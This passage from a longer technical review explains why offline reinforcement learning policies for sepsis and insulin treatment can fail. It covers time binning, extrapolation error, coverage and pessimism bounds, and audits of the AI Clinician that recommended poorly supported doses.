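Frost and colleagues used the UVA/Padova simulator of type 1 diabetes, which the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal studies, to test whether these distortions harm patients. They split 30 virtual patients, divided equally among adults, adolescents and children, into 18 for training, six for choosing between versions of a model and six for the final test. The simulator ran in 10-minute steps, and the team changed it so that the time between insulin decisions varied at random from 10 minutes to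 two hours.

A program trained by trial and error in the simulator took the place of the clinician. To leave room for improvement, the team used a copy of the program saved when it scored about 70 to 80 per cent of its best. They generated 10 million transitions from its decisions and prepared the data in several ways. They trained three algorithms on each version of the data: behavioural cloning, which copies the decisions in the data, and two leading offline methods, implicit Q-learning and conservative Q-learning. They ran the training 50 times for each combination of algorithm and data version. The baseline in the table is the performance of the program that generated the data.

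| Training data | Performance in the simulator | Estimate from past data |
|---|---|---|
| Original decision times | Both offline methods well above the baseline | Fairly accurate |
| Every 10 minutes, with a held dose split into separate decisions | Modestly above the baseline for implicit Q-learning only | Fairly accurate |
| Two-hour bins | No algorithm above the baseline | Much too high |
| Four-hour bins | All algorithms below the baseline, by as much as 60 per cent compared with the original timing | Much too high |

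For the binned data, the retrospective estimates were 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies' actual results. The estimates came from the same kind of binned records as the policies, so they contained the same distortions. A research team with only those records would have had reason to think that a harmful policy was ready for a clinical trial.

Even behavioural cloning, which copies the clinician's actions, did badly when trained on binned data. Nearly all its test episodes ended early because the patient's glucose had reached an extreme level.

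Frost and colleagues attribute the failures partly to unfamiliar states. Binned records contain sequences of events that never took place. A policy may learn doses that work well in those sequences, but giving those doses to a patient leads to states outside the real data.

The results from the 10-minute data need another explanation, because those data contain no averages or reversals. A policy trained on them learns to choose doses that can be corrected after 10 minutes, and such a dose may do harm if it has to stand for two hours. However, these policies also did worse than expected when the simulator allowed a decision every 10 minutes. Frost and colleagues suspect that errors compound, because treating a two-hour infusion as 12 decisions gives the policy 12 chances to reach an unfamiliar state. They did not test this explanation separately.

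The trial probably overstates the harm in some respects. Frost and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator tracks few variables, so averaging may remove a larger share of the useful information than it would in a hospital. The random gaps between decisions are also unrealistic, since doctors return sooner to a patient who is getting worse. The gaps averaged 65 minutes, so a four-hour bin merged three or four decisions, but it would merge fewer for a treatment that doctors adjust less often.

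The policies trained on four-hour bins were also never tested on a four-hour schedule. In the simulator they made decisions either every 10 minutes or at the random gaps, so some of the loss in performance may come from the change of schedule and some from the distorted data. In a hospital the two would often occur together, because a bedside system trained on four-hour steps would have to handle patients who need attention between steps. The final test also covered only six virtual patients, and 50 training runs cannot make up for that lack of variety.

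### How long should a step be?

If binning is harmful, shorter steps should help. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same 18,377 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III. They kept the 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor but scaled the fluid levels to the step length. They also devised rules for converting doses from one step length to another, so they could test every policy on data with each step length.

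The study used two versions of a method that restricts a policy to treatments clinicians were reasonably likely to give. One version estimates that likelihood once, from similar patients, and keeps the estimate fixed. The other trains a neural network to estimate it alongside the policy. Time steps of one and two hours gave the best and most stable results overall with the fixed estimate, but no step length was consistently better with the neural network.

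The differences were small. The score can be read as an estimated survival percentage, and the clinicians scored 94.1. On one-hour test data with the fixed estimate, the one-hour policy scored 95.8, the two-hour policy 96.3 and the eight-hour policy 93.3, with overlapping margins of error. On four-hour test data, all four policies scored between 94.4 and 94.9.

Shorter steps also make a policy harder to evaluate. One-hour steps produce about four times as many decisions from the same patients as four-hour steps, so a new policy has more opportunities to depart from what clinicians did. In a test set of roughly 2,750 stays, the effective sample size, which is the number of patients who in practice determine the estimate, was about 48 for the one-hour policy on one-hour data and about 306 for the eight-hour policy on eight-hour data.

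These results are compatible with the simulated insulin trial. Sun and Tang could judge their policies only from past records, which were binned too, so their estimates could miss the kind of failure Frost and colleagues found by running the policies. They also paired each treatment with measurements from the previous interval, the arrangement that can reverse cause and effect. With eight-hour steps, this can match a measurement with a treatment given almost 16 hours later. Their study gives a reason to question the four-hour convention but does not establish which step length would be safest for patients with sepsis.

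### Models that keep the timing or the history

A semi-Markov decision process allows the time between decisions to vary. If the next decision comes k time units later, the value of treatment a in state s under the best policy is

Q(s, a) = E[ ρ + γᵏ × max Q(s′, a′) ]

where E is the average over what might happen, ρ is the discounted reward collected during the interval, s′ is the state at the next decision, and the maximum is over the treatments a′ available there. With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, a reward that arrives after 23 days keeps 79 per cent of its weight. If a program counts the gap between two visits as a single step, the reward keeps 99 per cent.

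Fatemi and colleagues showed in a simple grid game that this correction can change which policy a program learns. Ordinary methods treated moves of different lengths as equal and settled on a route that incurred a penalty, while their semi-Markov versions found the best route. On the warfarin data, a semi-Markov policy adjusted doses in much the same directions as doctors had, with a slight preference for increases. This is more plausible than a policy that mostly leaves the dose unchanged, but it is not evidence that patients would do better.

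Semi-Markov models remove the need to invent states between visits, but the rewards in between may still have to be estimated. For warfarin, the team again interpolated linearly between INR readings. That method is accepted for this drug but would be hard to defend for blood pressure in septic shock, which can fall and recover between two readings. The models also take the timing of visits from past practice. A doctor may ask a patient to return in two days because of a concern that is not in the record, so the length of the gap can reflect information the model lacks. In the review by Frost and colleagues, only one of the 50 studies explicitly modelled irregular decision times.

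Recurrent state summaries address a different problem, the loss of history. A recurrent neural network reads a patient's measurements and treatments in order and updates a summary after each step. Sun and Tang used a summary of 128 numbers and trained the network to reconstruct the current measurements and predict the next ones. Such a summary can differ between a patient whose blood pressure is falling and one whose pressure is the same but rising. It can also reflect a hidden condition revealed by the patient's response to earlier doses.

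The method assumes, as Sun and Tang state, that the recorded history contains everything relevant. The network cannot recover a fact that left no trace in the record, or the order of events that binning has removed. In the simulated insulin trial, networks trained on four-hour bins performed below the baseline even though they had a recurrent layer.

Some hidden facts affect the record only through the doctors' decisions. In Oberst and Sontag's ward, a doctor who continues treatment when the three visible measurements are normal may be responding to low glucose. A recurrent network could learn this from the records and predict the patient's course quite well. But once the policy chooses the treatments, they no longer reflect what a doctor knew about the glucose, and a summary that relies on them will be wrong.

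## Why are value estimates wrong where data are thin, and how much data would be enough?

A policy learned from a hospital's records can be wrong even if the records are complete, correctly timed and free of hidden confounders, because some treatments have few cases in some states. Small samples can make a treatment's estimated value too high or too low. But a learning program selects the treatment with the highest estimate, so the errors that affect its recommendations are mostly overestimates.

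### How an overestimate spreads

Q-learning, a common family of methods, goes through the records one transition at a time. When a patient in state s received treatment a, earned reward r and moved to state s′, the program shifts its estimate of Q(s, a) towards the target

r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

The maximum is over all the treatments available in s′, including those the patient's doctor did not give. If one of them has hardly any cases there and its estimate is too high, the maximum selects it and the error enters the value of the earlier treatment. Later updates carry the error back to earlier states. Policy iteration, the AI Clinician's method, has the same weakness because it also switches each state to the treatment with the highest estimated value. In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) gave the name extrapolation error to errors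 in value estimates for states or treatments that the data do not support.

In an invented example, a state has 25 possible treatments, and 80 per cent of patients would survive under each. With the AI Clinician's rewards of 100 for survival and −100 for death, every treatment has a true value of 60. Each estimate of that value has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10. The highest of 25 such errors averages 1.97 standard deviations above zero, so a program that uses the highest estimate as the state's value will get about 80 on average.

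The error grows in an earlier state whose 25 treatments all lead to the one just described. The correct value of each treatment is 0.99 × 60, or 59.4, but the program starts from 0.99 × 79.7, or 78.9. If the estimates at this step have new errors of the same size, picking the highest adds another 19.7 points. The program values the earlier state at about 98.5, which is 39 points too high and almost the score for certain survival.

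If 80 per cent of patients survive, it takes 64 patients per treatment to bring the standard deviation of a value estimate down to a modest 10. With 13 patients per treatment, the average for a cell in the Boston data, the standard deviation is about 22, and there is a 76 per cent chance that at least one of the 25 treatments shows no deaths by luck.

Uneven data coverage makes overestimation harmful because it can change how treatments rank. If every treatment inherited the same error, their order would stay the same and the advice would be no worse. Suppose one treatment leads to a well-documented state worth 65, which the program overvalues by 2 points, and another leads to a sparsely documented state worth 60, which it overvalues by 20. The program will choose the second treatment because its estimated value is 80, compared with 67 for the first. Overestimation therefore tends to favour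 the treatments that lead to the least documented states.

The same thing happens within a single state. Suppose 300 patients received the usual treatment and 80 per cent survived, while three received a rare treatment under which only 70 per cent would survive in the long run. There is a 34 per cent chance that all three survive, in which case the program will prefer the worse treatment. Requiring at least five cases reduces that chance to 17 per cent. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this problem "spurious correlation". Errors average out to zero over repeated samples for a treatment fixed in advance, but not for one the program selected because its estimate was high, since the choice and the error come from the same data.

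Offline, nothing corrects these errors during training. Wanjari (2026), in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, describes the result as permanent overestimation of poor actions.

The example exaggerates the problem somewhat. Estimates for neighbouring doses often share their errors, so picking the highest one adds less bias, and a much better treatment will usually still rank first. But in sepsis the differences between reasonable doses are probably small compared with the errors, since doctors would already have settled which dose is best if the differences were large.

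### Tables of counts and neural networks

The AI Clinician stores its estimates in a table with one entry for each state and treatment. For a table of this kind, Fujimoto and colleagues derive the error exactly. Let P_data be the transition probabilities counted from the records, V_data the values computed from them, and error(s′) the average error over the treatments that the policy gives in s′. The true value minus the estimate is then

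error(s, a) = Σₛ′ [P(s′ | s, a) − P_data(s′ | s, a)] × [r + γ × V_data(s′)] + γ × Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) × error(s′)

The first sum is the error made at this step, because the counts give the wrong proportions of next states. The second is the error carried over from later steps. In the earlier example, the treatment with a true value of 35.6 leads to the better of two states with probability 0.7. If nine of the ten patients on record reached the better state, the program would estimate the treatment's value at 51.5. About one in seven samples of ten patients would be at least that favourable.

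If a treatment has no cases, its entry in the table keeps whatever value the programmer gave it at the start. On the AI Clinician's scale, a state in which most patients die has a negative value under every treatment that doctors tried, so an untried treatment that starts at zero ranks first. A starting value of −100 would rule it out. The programmer can at least see these entries and decide what to do with them. Entries in a table of counts also can't exceed 100 unless someone sets them higher, because they are averages of outcomes between −100 and 100.

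A neural network replaces the table with a formula that takes the measurements and the treatment and returns a value. It can give an estimate for any combination, which is useful when similar patients respond similarly, but the estimate can be badly wrong. For example, if survival improves as the vasopressor dose rises from none to moderate, a network may extend the trend to doses that nobody gave. Nothing in the output distinguishes this extrapolation from an estimate based on thousands of patients. Networks also fit common cases best, so their estimates for a treatment that doctors rarely gave may be poor even when the records contain a fair number of examples.

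Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated the problem with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They trained a standard neural-network program on data collected by three other programs: a million steps from a learner that added large random changes to its actions, the growing data of a second learner as it trained, and a million steps from an expert. In all three cases, the trained program did much worse than the one that had collected the data, and its value estimates were unstable or grew without limit. With the expert's data, it soon chose actions that the expert never took and failed to learn the task.

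In the second and most informative case, two programs used the same algorithm and learned from the same data, but only one of them chose the actions. That one improved steadily, while the other lagged far behind in every trial. The first program did better because it could act on its overestimates and correct them from the results.

More data of the same kind may not help. Levine and colleagues describe an experiment with another simulated robot in which performance rose and then collapsed during training. Larger datasets generally did not prevent the collapse, even though it looked like overfitting, in which a program memorises chance features of a small sample. A likely reason is that extra data from the same source contain few additional examples of the actions that were rare in the original data.

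A robot's joint forces vary continuously, so a network can overrate countless untried actions. Sepsis policies usually choose among 25 treatments, which offers some protection but does not solve the problem. Atari video games also have a short list of actions, and *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that existing methods did worse on them than the policy that had supplied the data. The methods with stable value estimates performed best. Some newer sepsis policies do not use a short list. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, let doses vary continuously and warn that this makes extrapolation error a greater problem.

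Levine and colleagues also cite a success, in which a robot used an ordinary form of Q-learning to learn to grasp objects from about 500,000 recorded attempts, although further practice still improved it considerably. They note that standard methods can also do very well when the data come from random actions, because then no action is unfamiliar. Hospital records, however, are very different from random data.

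### Drift through familiar choices

Unfamiliar treatments distort the value estimates during training, but unfamiliar states cause problems later. Levine and colleagues point out that training evaluates the policy only in states taken from the records, so it doesn't show what the policy will do in other states. The policy may first encounter those states when it is used to treat patients.

Suppose that at each step a policy has a 5 per cent chance of moving a patient out of the covered region. Over 13 steps, the average length of a Boston record, 51 per cent of patients (0.95¹³) stay inside and 49 per cent leave at some point. If those who leave never return, the average patient spends 3.8 of the 13 steps outside. Over 26 steps, the average patient spends 12 outside, so doubling the length of treatment more than triples the time spent where the estimates have no support. The same mechanism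 produces the worst-case result for imitation, in which errors grow with the square of the number of decisions.

The constant 5 per cent is a simplification. Some patients would drift back into the covered region, and a doctor who disagreed with the advice could bring others back. Patients near the edge of the region are also more likely to leave it than those in the middle.

A long sequence of doses can be rare even when each dose is common. If half of all doctors would choose a low fluid dose at every step, and their choices were independent, one patient in 8,192 would receive it 13 times in a row, or about two of the 17,083 Boston admissions. For a dose that a fifth of doctors would choose, the expected number is far below one. Real choices are not independent, since a doctor who gives little fluid in the morning may well give little in the afternoon, so the records probably contain more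 such patients than this. But doctors also change the dose when a patient fails to improve, which makes long runs rarer.

Reinforcement learning can evaluate a course of treatment even if no patient in the data went through all of it. It can join the first half of one patient's stay to the second half of another's if both passed through the same state. This is how it can find a policy better than any that a single doctor followed. The join is valid only if the Markov assumption holds, meaning that the state includes everything in the patient's history that affects what happens next.

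If the state includes the total fluid given since admission, a patient who has had 13 low doses will fall in a nearly empty cell, and the low count will show the lack of evidence. If the state includes only the current blood pressure and the latest dose, he will share a well-filled cell with people who received several litres more, and the program will use their outcomes to predict his.

### The concentrability coefficient

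The coverage ratio C compares the states and treatments that one policy would use with those in the records. The concentrability coefficient is the largest such ratio over every policy under consideration. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, define it step by step:

C_conc = the largest value of dₜ(s, a) / d_data,ₜ(s, a) over all policies, steps, states and treatments

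Here dₜ(s, a) is the probability that a patient under the policy is in state s and receives treatment a at step t, and d_data,ₜ(s, a) is the corresponding share of the records. The table shows this calculation for the first step of an invented example in which all patients start in the same state.

| Treatment | Share of patients who received it | Ratio for a policy that always gives it |
|---|---|---|
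| Fluid only | 90% | 1.1 |
| Fluid and a low vasopressor dose | 9% | 11 |
| High vasopressor dose | 1% | 100 |

The coefficient for this step is 100, whichever treatment is best. It would be infinite if the policies under consideration could also choose a treatment that nobody had received.

Fitted Q-iteration is a version of Q-learning that repeatedly refits its value estimates to the whole dataset. According to Xie and colleagues, it finds a nearly optimal policy if concentrability is finite and the value formulas satisfy completeness, which means that applying the Bellman update to any formula the program can represent gives another that it can represent. The number of samples needed then grows polynomially with the number of steps, the precision required and C_conc. It does not depend directly on the number of states, which is encouraging for medicine, where detailed patient descriptions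 produce an enormous number of states.

But the requirement also applies to policies that no doctor would consider. In one version of the Boston data, the least common of the 25 treatments was chosen in 1.9 per cent of decisions. A policy that gave this treatment to every patient at every step would have a ratio of at least 53 in at least one state. The guarantee for fitted Q-iteration depends on covering that policy, because the maximum could fall on any treatment in any state during training.

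### Pessimism and the coverage of one good policy

Pessimism lowers value estimates where data are thin, so that the policy avoids choices with little data. Suppose the program subtracts 100/√n percentage points from the survival rate of a treatment with n cases. The usual treatment, with 80 per cent survival among 300 patients, drops to 74 per cent. The rare one, with three survivors out of three, drops from 100 to 42 per cent, so the policy no longer chooses it.

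Jin and colleagues worked out what this achieves over a sequence of decisions. Their method starts at the last step and works backwards. At each step it estimates the value of every treatment, subtracts a penalty Γ(s, a), and passes the highest remaining value to the step before. The penalty has to be large enough that, with high probability, every estimate is within Γ of the value it would have if the transition probabilities were known. The learned policy then satisfies

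value of the best policy − value of the learned policy ≤ 2 × Σₜ E[Γ(sₜ, aₜ)]

where the expectation E follows a patient under the best policy.

The bound includes only the penalties along the best policy's own course of treatment. Treatments that this policy never uses can be poorly documented without loosening the bound, because the penalty keeps the program from treating their lucky results as real benefit. If the best choice in the table above is the low vasopressor dose, the relevant ratio is 11 instead of 100. The records therefore need to cover only the best policy, a weaker requirement that Xie and colleagues call single-policy concentrability and trace to Jin and colleagues and to *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021). When the records cover the best policy well, the gap shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of patients,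 so halving it takes four times as many patients.

A rough calculation shows how much less data the weaker requirement needs. To distinguish 80 per cent survival from 85 per cent with the usual error rates, a trial needs about 900 patients on each treatment. If all 18,750 cells of the AI Clinician's grid needed 900 cases, the records would have to contain about 17 million decisions. If only one treatment in each of the 750 states needed 900 cases, 675,000 decisions would be enough, provided they fell in the right cells. The Boston records contain about 250,000 decisions. The calculation ignores errors carried back from estimates at later steps, which would raise the requirement, and any sharing of information between similar cells, which would lower it.

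Pessimism cannot make up for missing data. If the best treatment has only three recorded cases, the penalty rules it out along with bad treatments that looked good by chance. Jin and colleagues show that when transitions and rewards are weighted sums of known features, no other method could do much better with the same data. The bound can also be too loose to be reassuring. An average penalty of 2 points at each of 13 steps guarantees only that the learned policy is within 52 points of the best, or 26 percentage points of survival on the AI Clinician's scale.

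### How many patients would passive records need?

The theory of pessimism takes the coverage of a good policy as given. But nobody knew which policy was good when the doctors made their choices, so there is no assurance that the records cover it. Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, examined what happens when researchers must fix a rule for choosing treatments before they collect any data and cannot adjust it to the results. With S states, A treatments and H steps, the number of patients needed in the worst case to come within ε of the best policy is at least proportional to

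A^min(S−1, H) / ε²

The proof uses a problem that works like a combination lock. In the simplest version, one treatment at each step keeps recovery possible, any other rules it out, and only the complete sequence brings a reward. If the data come from random choices, a given patient has a one in A^H chance of receiving the whole sequence. The exponent stops growing at S − 1 because a policy needs only one correct choice per state, however often patients return to it. The table leaves out ε and constant factors and assumes more states than steps.

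| Treatments | Steps | Possible sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 8 |
| 2 | 13 | 8,192 |
| 25 | 3 | 15,625 |
| 9 | 13 | 2.5 trillion |
| 25 | 13 | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ |

Random choice is the best fixed rule in this worst case. Uneven choices require more patients, because the factor A for each state becomes one over the probability of the rarest treatment there. If doctors give the rarest treatment 1 per cent of the time in every state, 13 steps require on the order of 10²⁶ patients. Even if the doctors' policy is already close to the best, closing half of the remaining gap can take exponentially many patients. Xiao and colleagues do not expect pessimism to have a major advantage over plain counting in the worst case.

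Jin and colleagues have a more hopeful result, a bound that is small if the records cover the best policy. This is compatible with the result of Xiao and colleagues, who show that for some problems, records of any realistic size almost certainly won't cover that policy.

Researchers need far fewer samples if they can sample any treatment in any state. The number needed then grows roughly in proportion to the number of states times the number of treatments, and as a polynomial in the length of treatment. A simulator allows such sampling, but a hospital can't put patients into septic shock to collect missing data.

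Sepsis is probably not much like a combination lock, because a patient who receives sensible care for most of a stay usually gets some benefit from it, and a single imperfect dose rarely prevents recovery. The figures in the table are therefore not an estimate of how many patients a sepsis policy needs. They do show that, without an assumption about the disease or about what doctors have tried, nobody can promise that a large enough hospital database will be sufficient. Xiao and colleagues add that the field's encouraging results almost always come from data collected by a slightly randomised version of a nearly optimal policy, a condition they consider unrealistic. Medicine may come closer to this condition than most fields, but nobody knows how close to optimal doctors' treatment of sepsis is.

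### Which assumptions do clinical data break?

Jin and colleagues assume little about how doctors chose treatments, and even allow for doctors changing their habits as they learned. But their guarantee needs the Markov assumption to hold for the recorded state, and unrecorded facts break that assumption. In the earlier example of patients with unrecorded low glucose, stopping treatment seemed to succeed in 761 of 805 cases, or 94.5 per cent. The penalty of 100/√n is only 3.5 points, which lowers the estimate to 91 per cent. That is still above the 87.5 per cent that would succeed if treatment stopped for everyone, because a penalty based on the number of patients corrects for chance but not for bias.

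The guarantees also assume that patients will respond after the policy is introduced as they did in the records, which may not be true in another hospital. They also require the penalty to be a valid upper bound on the error. For a table, the counts give such a bound if the Markov assumption holds. For other models, the bound depends on choosing the right form for the transitions, and researchers cannot use the records to confirm that choice in regions with no patients.

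Researchers can relax the Markov assumption by letting each decision depend on the patient's whole history. *POLAR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a pessimistic method for this setting, which statisticians call a dynamic treatment regime. At decision k, the history hₖ contains the current measurements and all earlier measurements and treatments.

Hardly any two patients share a complete history, so counting exact matches is hopeless. POLAR instead fits a model that predicts the next state from features of the history and treatment, written φ. It then calculates an uncertainty Γ for each combination, which is large where the records contain few similar cases, and subtracts a multiple of it from the reward:

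penalised reward = estimated reward − c × Γ(hₖ, aₖ)

The program learns its policy from the fitted model and the penalised rewards. Because it adds up rewards over the whole course of treatment, the penalties also lower the value of a treatment that leads to uncertain histories later.

Coverage needs a new definition too. For a model in which the next state is a weighted sum of the features plus random noise, Zhang and colleagues use a partial coverage coefficient:

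Cₖ = the largest value of E_best[(u·φ)²] / E_data[(u·φ)²] over all weightings u

Here u·φ is a weighted sum of the features, E_best is its average under the best policy and E_data is its average in the records. Suppose one feature is 1 for patients who have had two high vasopressor doses in a row and 0 for everyone else. If the best policy would give 30 per cent of patients two such doses in a row, and 3 per cent of patients in the records received them, the coefficient is at least 10. The coefficient has to be finite, but no exact history needs to recur. If the features omit something that matters, however, the coefficient can be small even when the real coverage is poor.

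Given enough computing time, POLAR's shortfall from the best policy is at most of order K²/√n, ignoring a logarithmic factor, where K is the number of decisions and n is the number of patients. Zhang and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case for this kind of model. The number of patients needed for a given precision therefore grows as K⁴, compared with K³ in earlier work on Markov models with a single set of transition probabilities. At that rate, 13 decisions require about 350 times as many patients as three.

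Growth with K⁴ is far slower than the exponential growth that Xiao and colleagues found, but the two results are compatible. The bound for POLAR treats the coverage coefficients as constants, but they can grow exponentially with the number of decisions.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on simulated patients with three decisions and two possible treatments. The simulated doctors chose the better treatment 95, 75 or 55 per cent of the time, and the datasets ranged from 50 to 20,000 patients. When doctors were right 95 per cent of the time, any penalty was better than none at every sample size, because the data contained little about the alternatives. When they were right 55 per cent of the time, small penalties or none worked best, and large ones made the policy too cautious. The choice of penalty mattered less as the datasets grew.

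They also applied POLAR to 16,265 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, with 25 possible treatments and 43 measurements at each decision. Rewards depended on an organ failure score instead of survival. Even though the team kept only the first three decisions for each patient, there are 15,625 possible treatment sequences, or about one patient for each. The estimated value was highest with a moderate penalty and lower with no penalty or a very large one. This agrees with the simulations, but the values are estimates from held-out records, and no patient was treated on POLAR's recommendations.

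POLAR also requires every patient's decisions to follow the same numbered stages, but doctors in intensive care act at irregular times. Zhang and colleagues leave that problem to future work, along with the amount of computation that longer courses of treatment require.

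## Have learned policies recommended treatments their data did not support?

Several research teams have examined the treatments that learned policies recommend, as well as the policies' estimated value. In sepsis, they found recommended doses that doctors had hardly ever given to patients in the same state. They also found bad recommendations caused by problems that a larger database would not correct, such as a missing diagnosis or an artificial end to the records.

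### Too little treatment for the sickest patients

Gottesman and colleagues applied a standard learning algorithm to their Boston sepsis data, and the resulting policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high organ failure scores. Clinicians had treated most such patients in the records aggressively, and many had died. The records included no equally ill untreated patients, so there was no evidence against the algorithm's estimate that minimal treatment might work better.

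In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020) found the same fault in a neural-network version of Q-learning trained on 7,956 sepsis patients from the same database. Doctors commonly gave the sickest patients the highest doses of both fluid and vasopressor, but the program rarely recommended doing so. Among patients with low organ failure scores, it recommended vasopressors five to seven times as often as doctors gave them.

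Confounding by severity makes treatment look harmful, so it cannot easily explain the overtreatment of milder cases. Sparse data could explain both errors, because in each group the program departed from what doctors usually did and had few cases on which to base its estimates. Lu and colleagues suggest that the program extrapolated beyond observed practice, but they also suspect that it failed to adjust fully for severity, and their comparison does not distinguish between these explanations.

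The data also gave little basis for choosing how often to use vasopressors. Training runs that differed only in their random start produced policies with similar estimated values, but the share of decisions in which these policies recommended no vasopressor ranged from 27 to 48 per cent.

A model can undertreat very sick patients even when it is not trained to choose actions with high estimated value. Ren and Liao (2026), in *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, tested a model trained to reproduce doctors' doses. They set each patient's lactate readings to a range of fixed levels and left the other measurements unchanged. Rising lactate is a warning sign in sepsis, but the model cut treatment by about 15 per cent as lactate rose, then partly restored it at extreme levels.

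Ren and Liao attribute this to comfort care. Doctors withdraw vasopressors from some dying patients with high lactate, and the records do not show that the goal of treatment has changed. If they are right, the problem is confounding, but they could not check this directly without labels for comfort care. Their test also creates hypothetical patients who may not resemble any in the data, such as one with extreme lactate and otherwise normal measurements, so part of the policy's response could be extrapolation.

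In another example from Gottesman and colleagues, the problem was a limited choice of treatments rather than thin data. They trained a policy that could decide only whether to intubate a patient, which means inserting a breathing tube for a ventilator, and it recommended intubation noticeably more often than doctors did. The policy had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, and intubation was the only care it could offer. When the team added fluid and vasopressors to its options, the overuse disappeared.

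### Six survivors out of six

The most detailed audit is of the AI Clinician. In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the system from its published code with 20,090 intensive-care admissions. They found 15 states in which doctors had given the recommended treatment at most 1 per cent of the time. In the state they examined most closely, which occurs 632 times in the training data, the typical measurements are nearly all normal apart from a slightly raised white cell count.

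| | Doctors' most common choice | Policy's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid over four hours | 30 ml | 848 ml |
| Vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) | None | 0.13 |
| Times given in this state | 161 | 6 |
| Patients who survived | 148 (92%) | 6 (100%) |
| Average reward, ignoring discounting | 84 | 100 |
| Highest death rate compatible with the data (one-sided 95% bound) | About 13% | About 39% |

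With a reward of 100 for survival and −100 for death, the common choice has an average reward of 100 × (148 − 13) / 161, or about 84, and the rare dose has an average of 100. A program that ignores sample size will choose the rare dose. The AI Clinician calculates a dose's value from the values of the next states, but Ji and colleagues conclude that it also learned that the rare dose leads to better outcomes.

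Six survivors out of six patients are weak evidence that the rare dose is safe. If its true death rate is q, the chance that all six survive is (1 − q)⁶. This chance falls to 5 per cent when q is 1 − 0.05^(1/6), or about 0.39, so the data cannot rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a death rate of up to about 39 per cent. If the rare dose had the same 8 per cent death rate as the common one, all six patients would survive about 60 per cent of the time. It would take 36 survivors in a row to show, with the same confidence, that the rare dose's death rate is below 8 per cent.

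One patient in this state was a woman recovering from coronary bypass surgery. Her doctors had started fluid and a vasopressor soon after the operation and greatly reduced or stopped them by the twentieth hour. Scans had shown signs of fluid in her lungs, and the doctors were using diuretics to remove the excess. The policy would have restarted both treatments. Ji and colleagues think this would have worsened the fluid in her lungs. She went home five days after surgery.

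Her case suggests that confounding, in addition to chance, may have made the rare dose look good. The model's inputs did not show that she had just had heart surgery, after which many patients need a vasopressor for a few hours and then recover. If the six survivors were patients like her, the dose was a sign of a planned operation and may have had little to do with their survival.

The policy often recommended treatments that doctors rarely chose. Ji and colleagues examined the 100 states where doctors had chosen the recommended treatment least often. On average, the records for each state contained 6.4 examples of the recommended treatment and 154.5 of the doctors' most common choice. These states accounted for 26.2 per cent of the transitions in the training data, so in a similar group of patients, about one in four recommendations would be based on only a few examples.

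In 99 of the 100 states, the doctors' most common choice included no vasopressor. The policy recommended one in 87 of them, and in 49 the dose was in the upper half of the range. Picking alternatives at random would produce roughly similar numbers, with a vasopressor in about 80 states and a high dose in about 40, because 20 of the 25 treatments include a vasopressor and 10 of those use one of the two highest dose levels. The comparison is rough because many of the 25 treatments were probably unavailable in a given state. Ji and colleagues say only that the high doses may be linked to small samples.

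Luck has the most influence when the real differences between treatments are small, and Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024) found signs in *How Consistent Are Clinicians?* that these differences are small. They trained models to predict how illness severity would change over the next 6 to 18 hours in 33,779 intensive-care patients. Adding the doses patients received during those hours hardly improved the predictions. Doctors' doses did vary, so Park and colleagues suggest that the variation was too small to affect outcomes measurably. They acknowledge that their models may instead have failed to capture the doses' effects.

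Newer systems face the same problem. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, compared two policies for choosing among 25 sepsis treatments. One chose the treatment with the highest estimated value, and the other chose the best of a few candidates drawn from a language model trained to imitate doctors. To evaluate each policy, the team divided its probability of giving a recorded treatment by the doctors' probability of giving it, and capped the ratio when it became too large. The policy that could choose any treatment needed more capping, which suggests that it strayed further from what doctors did.

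### The filter for rare treatments

The AI Clinician could not choose treatments that doctors had given fewer than five times in a state. In their 2019 reply, Komorowski and colleagues presented this filter as a safety feature and wrote that the system does not suggest decisions "nearly never taken in real life".

The filter requires a minimum number of cases for each treatment, regardless of how often doctors chose something else. In the state that occurs 632 times, a treatment can pass with only five cases, or 0.8 per cent. Even if all five patients survived, that result is compatible with a death rate of up to 45 per cent. The average of 6.4 cases in the 100 states is only just above the cut-off, as one would expect if the program often picked, from the treatments that barely passed, the one whose patients happened to do best.

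The developers' figures are compatible with this finding: in 237 states, doctors chose the recommended treatment at most 5 per cent of the time. A cut-off of 20 cases, as in the ICU-Sepsis simulation, would lower the upper bound on the death rate to 14 per cent for a treatment with no recorded deaths. It would also exclude more alternatives to usual care, including any that are better.

In some states no treatment passes the filter, so the code makes the policy give no treatment. Such a state can contain at most 100 decisions, four for each of the 25 treatments, so it probably describes unusual patients. If one of these patients is in deep shock and already on a vasopressor, the default amounts to advice to stop the drug. The output looks like any other recommendation, although it isn't based on a comparison of treatments. Ji and colleagues left these states out of their count of 100.

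### Records that end too soon

Ji and colleagues also used the rebuilt model to simulate what would happen to real patients under the learned policy. Doctors normally withdraw vasopressors before a patient leaves intensive care, but 52.8 per cent of the simulated stays that ended in discharge and survival ended with the patient still on one, compared with 4.9 per cent of equivalent real stays.

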